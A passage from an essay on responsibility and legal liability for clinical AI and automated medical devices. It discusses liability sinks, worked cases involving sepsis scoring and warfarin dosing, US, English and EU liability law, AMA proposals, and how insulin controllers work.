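When a system produces outputs continuously, a person can't sensibly accept responsibility for each one, but can still agree in advance to do a specific job, such as reviewing an insulin pump's glucose records every morning, investigating dangerous lows or telling patients about them. This commitment is more useful than a general promise to answer for whatever the system does. It also means that others can blame the person for neglecting the job.

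### Gaps worth tolerating

Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome in tragic choices, where a person can't satisfy every moral claim and feels guilty whatever they do. For example, a doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Leaving such choices to a machine could spare people some of this burden, but only if we don't insist on holding someone responsible afterwards. Danaher adds that gaps aren't always good and that some machines could make tragic choices harder.

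His argument applies better to a program that allocates ventilators than to an insulin pump. A pump that gives too much insulin is giving the wrong dose, not sacrificing one moral claim to satisfy another. Setting a sepsis alert threshold involves a harder trade-off, but a person usually makes that choice and has plenty of time to do so.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more general case for tolerating gaps, made by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller think we can likewise accept AI failures if the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

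Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable but object that the bridge comparison assumes we already know what reasonable precautions for AI are. Engineers have long experience with bridges, but there is much less agreement about how to test a clinical model or how often to check it after installation. This objection is serious today, though it weakens as standards improve. If a patient has fewer dangerous lows with a well-tested insulin controller than before, it seems reasonable to accept that nobody will be to blame for some of the remaining ones. The patient should still get help and an explanation when one happens.

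### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Blame can also fall on a person who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the people who built it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

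Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, apply a similar idea to legal liability in medicine. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing the legal liability for an AI's recommendations without having matching control over them, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Elish's idea is broader, covering blame of any kind, including in newspapers and internal investigations.

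Lawton and colleagues mainly criticise the advisory model. In their example, software recommends starting a patient with diabetes on insulin, and the clinician accepts the recommendation or replaces it. They think this reduces the clinician to a "sense check" on the machine. The clinician may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, while its confident advice makes them doubt their own assessment. They also have less opportunity to work out with the patient what the patient wants, which is what clinicians do best. Guidance from the English health service still requires a health professional to make the final decision and says that they may be legally accountable for it.

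Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician with the driver of a partly automated car. They write that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. This was too late for the driver to do anything, but they think a driver in the UK would probably still be liable.

They also explain why an injured patient's lawyers would prefer to sue the clinician. To win a product claim, the lawyers need to find and prove a defect in software that even its makers may not fully understand, which requires expensive experts. A negligence claim against the last person to make a decision needs less evidence. The clinician's employer is also vicariously liable and can afford to pay. The clinician is therefore "a softer target" even when others contributed more to the harm.

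Although the employer usually pays, the finding of fault is still against the clinician. Clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and some have killed themselves. Lawton and colleagues add that learning from a mistake can help a clinician recover, but it's difficult to learn from an error nobody can explain, and the clinician may learn only to switch the AI off.

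The article argues about what could happen and doesn't count cases in which it has. Lawton, a hospital's head of clinical AI, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his declared interests. The *Sampson* case partly supports the argument, since the negligence claim against the doctors continued and the one against HeartWise didn't. But the licence made the doctors responsible for interpreting the ultrasound images, which nobody had done, so they had more control than a liability sink does.

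Lawton and colleagues discuss several remedies. Clinicians and software companies could pay into a shared insurance scheme. Parliament could change product liability law so that it clearly covers software. The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors facing claims, also has proposals for changing this law. Developers could redesign a program that recommends insulin so that it instead predicts the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leaves the clinician and patient to discuss them. A more advanced program could talk to the patient directly and join the discussion like another member of the clinical team.

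These designs would give clinicians more real influence over a decision, which would make it fairer to hold them responsible. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician might remain liable. The designs would also help little with continuous outputs, since a patient and a doctor can't discuss each of 288 insulin doses a day. Shared insurance would still work, because it doesn't require anyone to have examined the harmful dose.

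### Following or rejecting AI advice

Experiments suggest that the public judges clinicians partly by whether they agreed with the AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

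Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided against the radiologist more often when an AI system had found the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too.

Participants read short written cases, whereas jurors in a real trial hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. The experiments also focused on the physician, so they provide little evidence about whether people blame clinicians instead of hospitals or developers. But if radiologists expect jurors to react this way, they have a reason to agree with the AI even when they see signs in the image that it's wrong. Physicians are supposed to be liable because they exercise independent judgment, but the threat of liability could then discourage them from exercising it.

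### A ward whose score fails silently

Suppose a hospital's laboratory renames a field in its records on a Monday. The sepsis program can no longer find patients' blood results, so it fills in normal values. It still shows a score for each of the 24 patients on a surgical ward, but the scores are too low. On Thursday night one nurse covers the ward. The hospital used to require observations every four hours, but changed to every six when it introduced the score. The nurse does the midnight round on time and finds nothing unusual. By the six o'clock round, one patient is seriously ill with sepsis. With the correct blood results, her score would have triggered an alert at two. She survives with permanent kidney damage.

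The failure that made this patient's score wrong has nothing to do with machine learning, and an ordinary test could have found it. Matthias's argument therefore doesn't show that nobody is to blame, even though nobody predicted the error. The developer could have made the program show a warning when blood results were missing, as the FDA recommends for decision support. The hospital could have checked the program after changing the laboratory records. If the developer knew about the fault from another hospital and kept quiet, its managers deserve blame. So do the hospital's managers if they reduced the observations without asking what would happen when the score stopped working.

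Suppose that the developer had included a warning, the hospital had tested it, and a rare combination of faults disabled it anyway. If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. The hospital still has to explain to the patient what happened, and the developer has to fix the program.

The nurse didn't endorse the low scores in either version; she had no reason to suspect them and no time to check them all. But her name is on the chart, and an investigator who asks who last saw the patient will reach her long before anyone asks about the renamed field. A lawyer could argue that a reasonable nurse would have checked on the patient between rounds. She becomes a moral crumple zone if the hospital disciplines her for missing the sepsis, and a liability sink if a court finds her negligent because no alert came, even if the hospital pays.

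A system's failure doesn't excuse everything the clinician using it does. Suppose the patient had told the nurse at two that she was shivering and felt terrible, and the nurse had looked at the low score and walked away. It would be fair to blame the nurse for ignoring the patient, but not for the software's failure.

Someone could have discovered the fault before Thursday by counting alerts, without examining any individual score. If the ward normally averages five alerts a night and they occur independently, the chance of a night with none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. One night without alerts should have made someone suspicious, and by Thursday morning there had been three in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 3 million. The nurse hadn't worked on the other nights and couldn't have known this. The hospital could have assigned someone to monitor the number of alerts, with the authority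 to bring back four-hourly observations when it fell to zero.

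## Dividing legal liability among clinicians, hospitals and developers

Liability for an injury depends on local law, so the same mistake can make a hospital liable in one country and a software company liable in another.

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, to prevent a stroke. His clinic adjusts the dose using the INR, a blood test whose result rises as the blood clots more slowly. His target is 2 to 3, and today's result is 1.8. Dosing software recommends raising his weekly dose from 35 mg to 42 mg, and the doctor accepts the recommendation.

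Two days earlier, another clinic started him on co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect. The prescription is in his record, but a fault stops the software from reading recent prescriptions. Eight days later he is bleeding heavily from the stomach, with an INR of 9. He survives but never returns to work as a bus driver.

The doctor had time to open the record or ask about new medicines but did neither. The developer sold software with a fault that ordinary testing could have revealed. The hospital installed it without testing it on a patient with a recent prescription.

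### The claim in the United States

In the United States, the driver would probably start with a malpractice claim against the doctor. The details vary by state, but he would generally need an expert to testify that a reasonable doctor would have asked about new medicines before raising the dose. He should find one easily, because warfarin's interactions are basic medical knowledge. The software's advice would not be a good excuse for failing to ask.

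He would also have to prove that the doctor's carelessness caused the bleeding. The proper comparison is with a careful doctor, who would have found the antibiotic, then cut the dose or repeated the blood test within days. The doctor's lawyers could argue that the increase made little difference because the antibiotic might have made him bleed even on 35 mg, but that argument only compares the increase with leaving the dose unchanged.

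The hospital is vicariously liable if it employs the doctor, but many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. The driver could also accuse the hospital itself of negligence for failing to test the software.

A claim against the developer would allege a defective design or inadequate warnings. This is harder, because courts may not treat the software as a product and the developer will argue that the doctor was supposed to check its output. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But he was talking about AI in general, and in *Sampson* the developer defeated the negligence claim.

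The doctor's malpractice insurer would therefore probably pay most of the compensation, perhaps with contributions from the hospital and developer in a settlement. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, similarly says that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

### The claim in England

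If the doctor works for an NHS hospital, the driver would sue the NHS trust that runs it. He would have to prove the same things as in the American malpractice claim, and NHS Resolution would pay if he won.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for products, but it may not help an injured patient. The Medical Protection Society says the courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026), from the law firm Marks & Clerk, says the position isn't entirely settled. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge, but generally not standalone AI.

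On that view, the driver might have a product claim if the faulty program were built into a blood-testing machine that displayed the dose, but not if the hospital had downloaded the same program, even though the advice and his injury would be identical.

He could still sue the developer for negligence, but he would have to prove that it owed him a duty of care and that a reasonable company would have tested the connection to the record. He has little reason to do this extra work when he has a strong claim against the trust. The trust would probably pay him and could then seek a contribution from the developer.

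### The claim under the EU directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Software already on the market by then stays under the older rules unless a later change is substantial enough that the law treats it as a new product.

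The driver can't normally sue a company under a directive, so he depends on his country's legislation. If that country misses the deadline for implementing the directive, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but his claim may still be weaker.

The developer counts as a manufacturer. So do drug and device companies that build AI into apps or patient-support programs, according to *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Cognizant. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the driver can sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

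He has to prove that the software was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. The directive helps him in two ways:

- If he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

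A developer might argue that it supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim over a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The warfarin software seems different, because it miscalculated a dose from one patient's data.

The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the driver. The developer could be liable for the whole injury and might then try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law. The driver could also sue the doctor or hospital directly, but those claims depend on national rules about fault.

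| | United States | England | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest claim | Malpractice by the doctor | Negligence by the doctor, against the NHS trust | Defective software, against the developer |
| Main thing to prove | A reasonable doctor would have found the antibiotic | The same | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Main obstacle for a claim against the developer | Software may not be a product | Software may not be a product | The developer may rebut the presumptions |
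| Who probably pays most | The doctor's insurer | NHS Resolution | The developer or its insurer |

This defect is fairly easy to prove because the connection was broken. Suppose instead that the software had read every prescription but its estimate was still wrong for this patient, as it is for a small share of patients. The driver would then have to argue that people are entitled to expect better. That is difficult if the software makes fewer errors than doctors, so even strict liability may leave some injured patients without compensation.

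### Following or rejecting the advice

Suppose instead that the driver takes no antibiotic, his INR has been low for a month, and the software correctly recommends more warfarin. The doctor distrusts the recommendation and leaves the dose unchanged, and the driver has a stroke. He can now sue the doctor for rejecting the advice. Phillips reports that Medical Protection calls this a bind, because doctors may face claims whether they follow bad advice or reject good advice.

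| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Usually no injury from the advice | Negligent if a reasonable doctor would have caught the error |
| The doctor rejects it | Negligent if the doctor had no defensible reason | Usually no injury from the advice |

English law judges both decisions by the same test: a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors reject it. The test comes from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed about these precautions at the time, and the defendants won. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) applies the test to clinical software.

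*Bolitho* (1997) added the requirement that accepted practice have a logical basis. The case concerned a child who died after a doctor failed to intubate him, and the defendants won again because the professional judgment was defensible. If every doctor at the driver's clinic accepted warfarin doses without asking about new medicines, however, a court could reject that practice as illogical, since asking takes a minute and can prevent a fatal drug interaction.

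These tests make the dilemma less severe than it sounds. If responsible doctors disagree about a piece of AI advice, one doctor can follow it and another reject it without either being negligent. Courts judge the doctor's reasons, and a bad outcome doesn't prove those reasons were bad. Still, there is no established body of cases on how courts will apply these tests to AI, and doctors may reasonably worry that hindsight will influence a judge or jury.

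Even when software outperforms doctors on average, that does not settle whether a particular doctor should have to follow it. Berz cites a study of 2,100 written cases in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of doctors, and combined groups of people and AI did better than either alone. But if dosing software is right 90% of the time and the average doctor 80%, a warfarin specialist who is right 95% of the time would do worse by always following the software.

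Berz therefore argues that a duty to follow a recommendation requires three conditions:

1. The software's use is lawful and appropriate for the patient.
2. A body such as NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, has endorsed the software, or doctors generally accept it.
3. The doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, the doctor can reject the advice for a good reason, such as evidence that the software performs badly in similar patients, but not because of general unease. An endorsement also helps a doctor who follows the advice, but it doesn't excuse the doctor for ignoring the instructions or other evidence about the patient. The doctor who missed the antibiotic would probably be negligent even if NICE had recommended the software.

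The third condition is the most questionable. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because good trials show that the drugs are effective. If equally good trials showed that following a particular dosing program prevented strokes, a doctor would need a better reason to ignore it than the lack of an explanation. Berz replies in effect that drug trials meet clear standards that AI testing doesn't yet meet. That is a reason to demand better trials. Explanations don't reliably help clinicians recognise wrong advice, as the experiments with radiologists showed.

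American physicians face a similar bind, and their licensing boards add to it. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards advised that physicians who choose to use AI are responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations and should be ready to give their reasons. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that legal scholars writing in *JAMA* had earlier advised physicians to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it.

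### Missing records

A doctor's reasons are useful in court only if there is evidence of them. If the hospital keeps the final warfarin dose but deletes the software's recommendation and the medication list it used, the driver can't prove that the list omitted the antibiotic, and the doctor can't prove what was on the screen.

According to Berz, English courts may hold missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. In *Keefe*, an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court looked more favourably on the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court drew no adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The hospital would therefore be in a weaker position if a regulation or professional rule required it to save the software's output.

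The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. A patient who first sees a lawyer a year after the injury may find that the logs no longer exist. Hospitals have good reason to keep them longer, for the patient's sake and to show that their staff acted reasonably.

### Proposals for English law

Medical Protection published a paper in June 2026 calling for legal reform to protect clinicians whose decisions AI has influenced. Its concerns include AI scribes and triage algorithms as well as treatment recommendations. Like Lawton and colleagues, Medical Protection argues that clinicians may become liability sinks, and it contrasts the gap in English product liability with the EU's reform.

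Bringing software under the Consumer Protection Act would give the driver a second strong claim. He could still sue the trust, and his lawyers might prefer to if carelessness were cheaper to prove than a defect. The reform would help doctors most where the software was clearly faulty and a reasonable doctor would have missed the error, because patients in those cases currently have the weakest claim against anyone else.

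The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a different approach in its consultation draft earlier in 2026, with a final version planned for July. It set out how existing law applies to AI and emphasised that negligence law is flexible. A court can examine everyone who built, sold, installed or used the software, and decide who owed a duty to the patient and who breached it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans its own review of product liability.

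Phillips thinks patients and doctors both need protection. Patients don't choose the software, and its supplier may be abroad or insolvent. Doctors can't be expected to evaluate every program they use, but someone who buys software for a hospital should assess it and arrange continued monitoring. Negligence is an uncertain standard because nobody knows yet what a "reasonable" hospital does before installing AI. Professional bodies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing standards, which courts take into account.

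Compensation could also be separated from fault. New Zealand has long compensated people for treatment injuries without requiring proof of negligence. Berz suggests considering no-fault schemes for particular areas where opaque software makes it impracticable to work out who caused an injury. Injured people would then get money sooner, but if all hospitals or developers contributed equally, each would have less reason to prevent the next injury. Charging higher contributions to those with worse safety records would reduce this problem.

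### The American Medical Association's proposals

In a survey by the AMA (2026), 81% of US physicians said they used AI in their practices. Clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions they considered essential for trusting and adopting AI. The AMA published three sets of proposals in autumn 2026.

On 13 October, the American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

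An issue brief dated 29 October addresses liability by giving physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the brief's rationale that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

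In the driver's case, this principle would probably divide liability among the developer, which controlled the code that read prescriptions, the hospital, which could have tested it, and the doctor, who could have asked one question. The principle doesn't set percentages, but the developer's share should be much larger if it already knew about the fault and hadn't told the hospital.

The House of Delegates, the AMA's policymaking body, went further on 9 November. It called for laws that would:

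- protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient
- protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation
- place liability for a defective product on its vendor, manufacturer or distributor
- make hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible when they require physicians to use a product that causes harm
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance

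Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* together describe these. The first two would remove the double bind by protecting physicians whether they follow or reject AI advice.

How much they would protect the driver's doctor depends on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions require clinicians to review current medicines before accepting a dose, the doctor didn't use the software as intended and gets no protection. Developers would then have an incentive to add instructions requiring clinicians to verify everything. Unless the law also requires realistic instructions, letting developers define intended use could leave physicians with a protection that rarely applies.

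The proposal about compulsory use is better justified. A physician who must use a program and can't check its data lacks the control that would make liability fair. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't verify. The hospital is better able to prevent that error because it chose the program and can stop using it.

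Three days later, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. The proceedings cover modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce, according to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026). The boards' involvement matters because they can discipline a physician whatever happens in court. If a law only blocked the driver's claim for damages, a board could still ask why his doctor ignored the antibiotic.

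### Objections to protecting doctors

The best objection to the AMA's policy is that the doctor may be the only person who can still prevent an injury. The developer didn't know that the driver had started an antibiotic, but the doctor could have found out by asking. If doctors face no liability for failing to ask, some may become less careful. The AMA can point to the trial in China, where telling physicians that they were fully responsible didn't make them more accurate, but that trial didn't expose anyone to a real lawsuit.

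A narrower law would avoid most of this problem by protecting doctors from liability for errors that a reasonable doctor couldn't have caught. But malpractice law is already supposed to do that, so the new law would mainly end such cases earlier and make their outcomes more predictable.

Patients' lawyers can also object that a law protecting the doctor could leave the patient with less money. Suppose the driver's injuries are worth $1 million, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the doctor. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the driver could receive just $600,000. The developer could still reduce its share by blaming the doctor, even though the doctor would no longer have to pay. Legislators could prevent this shortfall by making the developer or hospital pay the doctor's share, but either would then be paying for the doctor's carelessness.

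The same lawyers would probably welcome compulsory insurance, because a small AI company might not have $600,000 and the driver would recover little from a judgment against an insolvent company.

Developers can reasonably say they don't control how a hospital connects their software to its records, whether staff install updates, or what doctors ask their patients. They may respond to greater liability by raising prices or keeping useful products out of medicine. Device makers also resist some duties that would apply before any injury. According to Bettelheim, their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

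Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems' performance, because many systems are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to find. That is fair for flaws inside the model. But the driver's hospital could have entered a test patient with an antibiotic and seen that the new prescription wasn't reaching the dosing software, which didn't require understanding a neural network.

### Contracts that return the cost to hospitals

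Even if courts hold developers liable, a contract may make the hospital pay. In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from certain claims. If the hospital's licence includes one in the developer's favour, a court could order the developer to pay the driver $600,000, and the developer could then recover that sum from the hospital. A limitation clause caps what the hospital can recover from the developer, perhaps at one year's licence fee.

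An indemnity can help a developer even after a court has found it liable, unlike the licence term in *Sampson* that left medical decisions to the clinic. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October brief singles out indemnity clauses.

A developer's licence generally doesn't stop an injured person who never signed it from suing the developer. The EU Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids contract terms that limit the manufacturer's liability to an injured person. But a hospital that promised to reimburse the developer may still have to do so, depending on national contract law. A reform that changes only whom injured people can sue may therefore leave hospitals paying as before.

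It is sensible for a hospital to indemnify a developer for something the hospital controls, such as using the software on children when the developer tested it only on adults. A clause that also covers defects in the code removes much of the developer's financial reason to fix them. A small hospital may have little power to refuse such a clause from a large supplier, which is an argument for banning these clauses by law.

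Large hospital systems are now negotiating over AI agents, which can take several actions without a person approving each one. Anderson, quoted in Tanner, describes a "standoff" between these hospital systems and the leading AI laboratories. Hospitals worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. They may be reluctant to accept an indemnity for behaviour that neither side can predict well.

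### Developers who accept liability

When software acts without a clinician's decision, its developer can no longer blame the clinician for missing an error. Some developers have responded by accepting liability. The best-known early example is the developer of LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), which screens for diabetic eye disease. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist.

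In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that screens retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, to give its result without a clinician interpreting the images. In the 900-person trial that supported the decision, the system detected about 87% of people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. At that detection rate, if 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the system would miss about 26 of them.

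Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, has argued that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors when clinics use it properly, and the company has said that it carries malpractice insurance. The AMA has also held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis. Under this division, the developer would be liable if the software cleared a patient with serious disease, while the clinic would be liable if the software recommended a specialist and nobody at the clinic arranged the appointment.

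A promise to accept liability doesn't automatically compensate all 26 missed patients. Unless the promise covers every missed case, a patient may still have to show that the system was defective or performed worse than it should have. The insurance matters mainly because it provides money if the patient's claim succeeds.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. As announced, the pilot covered about 190 common medicines and excluded pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance. According to Tanner, Anderson thinks this may be a sign that technology companies are starting to share liability. He also said Utah was considering shared liability.

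The published evidence for the system was limited when the pilot began. Doctronic said that its treatment plans had matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure doesn't show whether the system or the clinicians were right in the four cases where they disagreed, whether both were wrong in any of the others, or how well the system handles renewals. A test of renewals would need to follow patients afterwards and count the harms that a careful prescriber would have prevented.

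Physicians objected at an AMA meeting in June 2026. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, said that prescription renewals for conditions such as diabetes and depression, or for anticoagulants, are "not merely administrative transactions" (MedPage Today, reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). The academy supports AI where physicians can verify the output.

The bus driver's case shows why she has a point. If software had renewed his warfarin at the old dose of 35 mg without accounting for the antibiotic, he might still have bled. Renewing the same prescription can be wrong when the patient's circumstances have changed. But a patient who runs out of warfarin while waiting for a doctor may have a stroke, so a fair evaluation also has to count the harm from delays.

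If an automated renewal of an anticoagulant injured a patient, the developer would be the obvious defendant, because no doctor accepted that renewal. The patient's lawyers might also sue the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets, or the doctor who first prescribed them if that doctor had stopped arranging blood tests. Insurance would pay only for claims the policy covers, and only up to its limit. A regulator could require the developer to insure against a serious bleed and to compensate patients without first blaming the pharmacist, before letting such software renew anticoagulants.

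An opinion article in *JAMA* argues that AI alone is likely to give better care in cognitive tasks than physicians, whether or not they use AI, as reported in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Two of its authors, the head of a medical AI company and the founder of a venture-capital firm, may profit if others agree. If the article is right, keeping a physician in each decision just to have someone to sue would make care worse, and developers would be the natural parties to insure against the remaining errors.

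## Authorising a closed-loop device

After an operation, a patient may give herself morphine by pressing a button on a pump. A clinician sets the pump to give 1 mg per press and then lock for six minutes, which limits her to 10 mg an hour. Nobody approves each dose, but the clinician is responsible for choosing the treatment and its settings, and for making sure that somebody checks her breathing.

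This is authorisation, or approval in advance for a system to act within set limits. It differs from endorsement in several ways:

| | Endorsement | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinician judges | One output | A system, its settings and its limits, for one patient |
| When | Before that output takes effect | Before the first output, and again at each review |
| On what evidence | Independent grounds, such as the scan itself | Trials, the patient's history and later records |
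| What the clinician can do | Reject the output | Change the settings or stop the system |
| What the clinician answers for | Accepting the output | The choice of system, its settings and the follow-up |

A patient who has had too much morphine usually gets sleepy and stops pressing the pump's button. An insulin controller lacks this safeguard because it keeps running while its user sleeps, so its safety depends more on its limits and alarms.

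### An insulin controller, step by step

Control-IQ, made by the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, is a hybrid system that runs on an insulin pump. Suppose a nine-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes uses it and has just eaten a biscuit without telling anyone. His glucose is 150 mg/dL and rising. In its standard mode, the original version of the system works like this:

1. A sensor under his skin sends a glucose reading to the pump every five minutes.
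2. The algorithm uses recent readings and the insulin still working in his body to predict his glucose 30 minutes ahead. It predicts 190 mg/dL.
3. The pump gives more background insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL and less if it is below 112.5. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour.
4. Hard limits restrict these changes. The pump stops background insulin if the prediction is below 70 mg/dL, and never gives more than 6 units as one automatic correction.
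5. If the algorithm still expects his glucose to fall too low, the pump sounds an alarm so that he or his parents can treat it with sugar.
6. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump falls back on the background rates that his clinic programmed.

The size of the correction depends partly on the clinic. It has entered a correction factor of 50, meaning that one unit of insulin lowers the boy's glucose by about 50 mg/dL. The algorithm works out how much insulin would bring him from 190 down to 110 and gives 60% of it. With no earlier insulin still working, that is:

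(190 − 110) / 50 × 0.6 = 0.96 units

Tandem chose the 30-minute prediction, the target of 110 and the 60%. The clinic chose the correction factor, the background rates and the amount of insulin for each gram of carbohydrate. The boy and his parents enter his meals, switch modes for exercise, replace the tubing and respond to alarms.

Suppose the clinician typed 25 instead of 50. The pump gives 1.92 units, twice as much as it should, and also doubles later corrections. No dose exceeds a hard limit, and the pump works as designed. If the patient's glucose falls dangerously low, the clinician is at fault for the setting, even though she saw none of the doses. Tandem is at fault if she entered 50 and a programming error made the pump use 25.

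### Evidence from insulin trials

Trials of insulin controllers often measure time in range, the share of the day a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The review *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues in 102 children aged two to five. Two-thirds used the Control-IQ controller for 13 weeks, and the rest continued with an ordinary pump or injections, along with a glucose monitor. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the controller and from 54.9% to 55.9% without it. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 15.3), or about three hours a day. Staff set up 81% of the controllers remotely.

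Controllers also help many people with type 2 diabetes. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 adults and found that controllers increased the share of time with normal glucose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

A controller can help different patients in different ways. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial of older Medtronic systems in 252 people aged 2 to 80, grouped by their starting HbA1c, a laboratory measure of average glucose over about three months. Among those who started above 8%, HbA1c ended 0.7 percentage points lower with the controller than with injections. Among those who started at 8% or below, the main benefit was safety, since the controller reduced time below 70 mg/dL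 by 4.8 percentage points, or more than an hour a day.

These results give a clinician good reason to offer a controller to many patients, but not to everyone. Kidney failure, for example, changes how long insulin stays in the body. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully closed-loop system and conventional treatment for 20 days each. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time with the controller and 37.7% on conventional treatment, a large improvement that still left it out of range for nearly half the day.

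One participant had a severe low during the closed-loop period while the algorithm wasn't running. The algorithm therefore can't have chosen the dose that caused it, but a clinician who authorises a controller also has to plan for the times when it is off.

### An app update that drained pump batteries

In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of the iPhone app that accompanied its Control-IQ pump because a fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly. The resulting Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery, and some pumps shut down earlier than users expected. According to the FDA, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths by 15 April 2024. Users kept their pumps and installed a corrected version of the app.

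A person with type 1 diabetes whose pump stops can become seriously ill within hours, because the body makes little or no insulin. Tandem was responsible for testing the app before release, and that testing failed. The dosing algorithm was not at fault, and its limits on each dose could not protect users from getting no insulin at all. A clinician who had approved the pump two years earlier could not have tested an app that didn't exist yet. Users could respond to a low-battery alarm, though some were presumably asleep, and being able to respond doesn't make them responsible for the fault.

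### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

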